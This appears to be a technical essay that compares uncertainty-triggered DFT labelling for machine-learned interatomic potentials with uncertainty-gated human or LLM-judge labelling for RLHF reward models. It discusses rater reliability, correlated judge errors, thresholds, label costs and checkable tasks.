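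How well people can judge a response that is unfamiliar to the reward model probably depends on why it is unfamiliar. People can easily reject an answer padded with repeated apologies, even if the reward model has never seen one. But they may judge a long proof in an unusual style no better than the reward model does. The reward model's estimated epistemic uncertainty could be high in both cases.

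The number of labels needed per pair rises quickly as raters become less reliable. If each rater picks the better response 75% of the time, the majority of nine independent raters is right 95% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 65 raters. To test whether raters are less reliable on flagged pairs, a developer could ask the same people to judge flagged pairs and random pairs twice, a few days apart. If they repeated their own judgements much less often on the flagged pairs, each halt would need more labels per pair, or raters with more expertise.

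### A stronger language model as the reference

A language model that reasons before it answers can catch errors that a reward model misses. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore style and notice small differences in content, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.6% for a leading reward model and 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1. They used DeepSeek-R1 to judge uncertain pairs during policy training. They expect less benefit on pairs where the uncertainty comes from disagreement between people, since a better judge cannot remove that uncertainty.

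The judge may also make the same mistakes as the reward model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a fast classifier that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. They gave three language models 84 questions on which Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label. The language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

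Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated sending the classifiers' uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Using a more expensive model from each company did not solve the problem. But some of these errors may be faults in the human labels. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those.

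As with committees of potentials, shared errors make several judges worth less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges a group of n is worth when its members' errors have an average correlation ρ:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten open-weight judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps little, since even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result on another task, where all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items.

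Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07, so a weaker judge can reveal errors that the stronger ones share.

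Developers can use a small set of trusted labels to test whether the reward model and the judge make the same errors. Suppose experts label 1,000 pairs, and the reward model is wrong on 200 and the judge on 100. If the errors were independent, the judge would be wrong on about 20 of the reward model's 200 errors. If the judge is instead wrong on 70, it can correct at most 130 of them. Some errors overlap because certain pairs are hard for everyone, so the comparison should use pairs of similar difficulty.

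The trusted pairs need to include some on which the reward model is confident. Jev and the language models shared errors most often where Jev was most confident, and an uncertainty threshold would never send those pairs to the judge. The trusted labels also have to come from outside both models, for example from problems with known answers. Labels from ordinary raters may not be enough, because all three language-model judges examined in *Whose Gold?* agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Such a judge could look accurate against crowd labels while repeating mistakes experts would catch.

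### Labelling only the uncertain part

Most potentials add up energy contributions from small neighbourhoods, so Hodapp and Shapeev could label the region around a dislocation without labelling the whole system. DFT also returns a force for each atom, so the label shows where the prediction was wrong.

The approach fails when distant atoms matter. The potentials that Kellner and colleagues used ignore everything beyond 4.5 Å, so they did not produce solid noble gases, whose atoms attract each other weakly over longer distances. A larger cut-off could fix this but would require more computation.

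Text has no fixed cut-off distance beyond which one part stops affecting another. A wrong sign in the second line of a solution can invalidate the last line, and the value of a paragraph can depend on the request. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the example of a user who once asked for explanations suited to their profession and now wants a general overview. An accurate, well-written paragraph about the profession could still make the answer worse.

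Step-level scoring offers a partial substitute. A reward model scores each step of a solution, and a person or judge checks the first doubtful step together with everything before it. If that is step 12 of 40, the checker can skip the last 28. This works best when a step can be judged from the earlier steps alone, as in most mathematical derivations. But a solution can consist entirely of valid steps and still not answer the question, so someone also has to judge the whole solution.

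Another option is to divide the judgement by criterion instead of by position. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicts a preference from a weighted sum of features, such as relevance and unwarranted personal assumptions. It predicted 72.8% of clear preferences correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the pair directly. The sum resembles the energy formula, but each feature describes the whole response. A rater would know from a large uncertainty about one feature what to check, but not which sentence to read.

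### Physical and arbitrary thresholds

A user can calculate the consequences of a force error. If the force on an atom is wrong by 0.06 eV/Å while the atom moves 0.1 Å in the direction of the error, the calculated energy change is off by 6 meV, about a quarter of the thermal energy at room temperature. The user can then decide whether that is acceptable for the property under study.

The direction of motion matters too. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, express the rate at which force errors change the true energy as

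Σ v_i · (F_i,predicted − F_i,DFT)

where v_i is the velocity of atom i. An error at right angles to the motion contributes nothing at that moment. They simulated 474 atoms at the boundary between lithium and a battery electrolyte, starting from the same positions and kinetic energy but with two different directions of motion. One direction produced an 11.6% larger maximum force error after 0.25 femtoseconds but changed the energy by 36.1% less. A limit on force error is therefore only an approximate limit on harm, but users can calculate how approximate it is.

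A fixed tolerance also gives each check a clear result. Kang, Wan and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.25 eV/Å in a test on 302 configurations of a water molecule. A program with calibrated uncertainties used 75 DFT calculations and accepted no forces outside this tolerance, while one that ran DFT on every fourth configuration used 76 and accepted 21 such forces. When the tolerance is badly wrong, the simulation often fails visibly, as when two lithium atoms come impossibly close.

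The difference between two reward scores measures how strongly raters agree, not how much harm a wrong choice would do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 2.9 means that about 95% of raters prefer one response, and a difference of 0.85 means that about 70% do. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the neater of two layouts, but only 70% prefer a safe medical answer to one that recommends a dangerous dose, because some raters don't notice the danger. An error of 0.85 in the reward difference could then cancel the preference for the safe answer, while a larger error in the other comparison would affect only the layout.

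A bad reward is also harder to notice than a collision between simulated atoms. A padded or subtly wrong answer looks much like a good one, and the training run continues normally. Developers therefore have to set the tolerance separately for each kind of task, based on what happens if someone relies on a bad answer.

### Cost and delay

The examples below give a rough idea of how much time or money a label takes. The DFT figures come from Usman and colleagues, for their 149-atom cluster. The other figures are calculated from the payments and running times that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and Rao and Callison-Burch report.

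| Reference | One label | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Energy and forces for 149 atoms | 160 GPU-seconds | 20 seconds on eight GPUs |
| Person | Usable comparison of two responses | About $0.74 | About 3 minutes of work |
| Language-model judge | Verdict on one criterion | $0.0004 to $0.004 | 0.2 to 1.3 seconds on average |

The human figure assumes half an hour's pay at $14 an hour for each of 87 people, who provided 821 usable comparisons. It includes pay for the time they spent describing themselves and their preferences, but not platform fees or pay for people whose work was discarded. The judge's times are averages over many simultaneous requests, so a single verdict takes longer.

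Even at these prices, the number of labels matters more than the cost of each one. Chepkasov and colleagues report that some potentials for simple systems need fewer than 100 DFT calculations, which would take about half an hour at 20 seconds each. A potential for eight crystal structures of aluminium needed 6,300 calculations, or about 35 hours at the same speed. For a reward model, having nine raters judge each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $6,700 and take nearly 480 hours of work. Once the developer had recruited them, a hundred people could finish in about five hours.

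Melikidze and colleagues cite the expense of human labels, especially in expert fields, as a reason to use fewer of them, and their experiments used a large language model as the annotator. An automated judge that costs less than a cent per verdict could return its verdicts during a short pause in training. Developers could then save human labels for auditing the judge.

### Tasks with checkable answers

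Human preference matters less when a program can check a response, for example by running tests on code or comparing an answer with a known solution. Such a check normally gives the same result when repeated, and it applies the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar responses. It also has a natural threshold, since a response either passes or fails.

The check may still cover only part of what matters. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared automatic marking of multiple-choice answers with human review. The two agreed on the chosen option for 98.1% of responses, but on whether the response as a whole was correct for only 85.6%, mainly because some responses justified the right option with wrong reasoning. A reward based only on the option would not penalise a policy for that reasoning.

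Free-form answers are harder to compare with a known solution, so developers often use a language model to grade them. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) tested this with 100 judgements per grader and task. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 4% on general questions but 15% on school maths, where all its errors involved units. GPT-4o had no false positives on maths but rejected correct answers relatively often. Training against Gemma-2-27b could lead a policy to make more unit errors.

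When a check is fast and complete, the developer can use it as the reward without a reward model. The closest match to DFT is a check that is reliable but slow, such as a long series of software tests or a laboratory measurement. A reward model can then predict the result, and the program can run the check only when the prediction is uncertain. As with DFT calls, the uncertainty threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do relative to the time and money the check takes.
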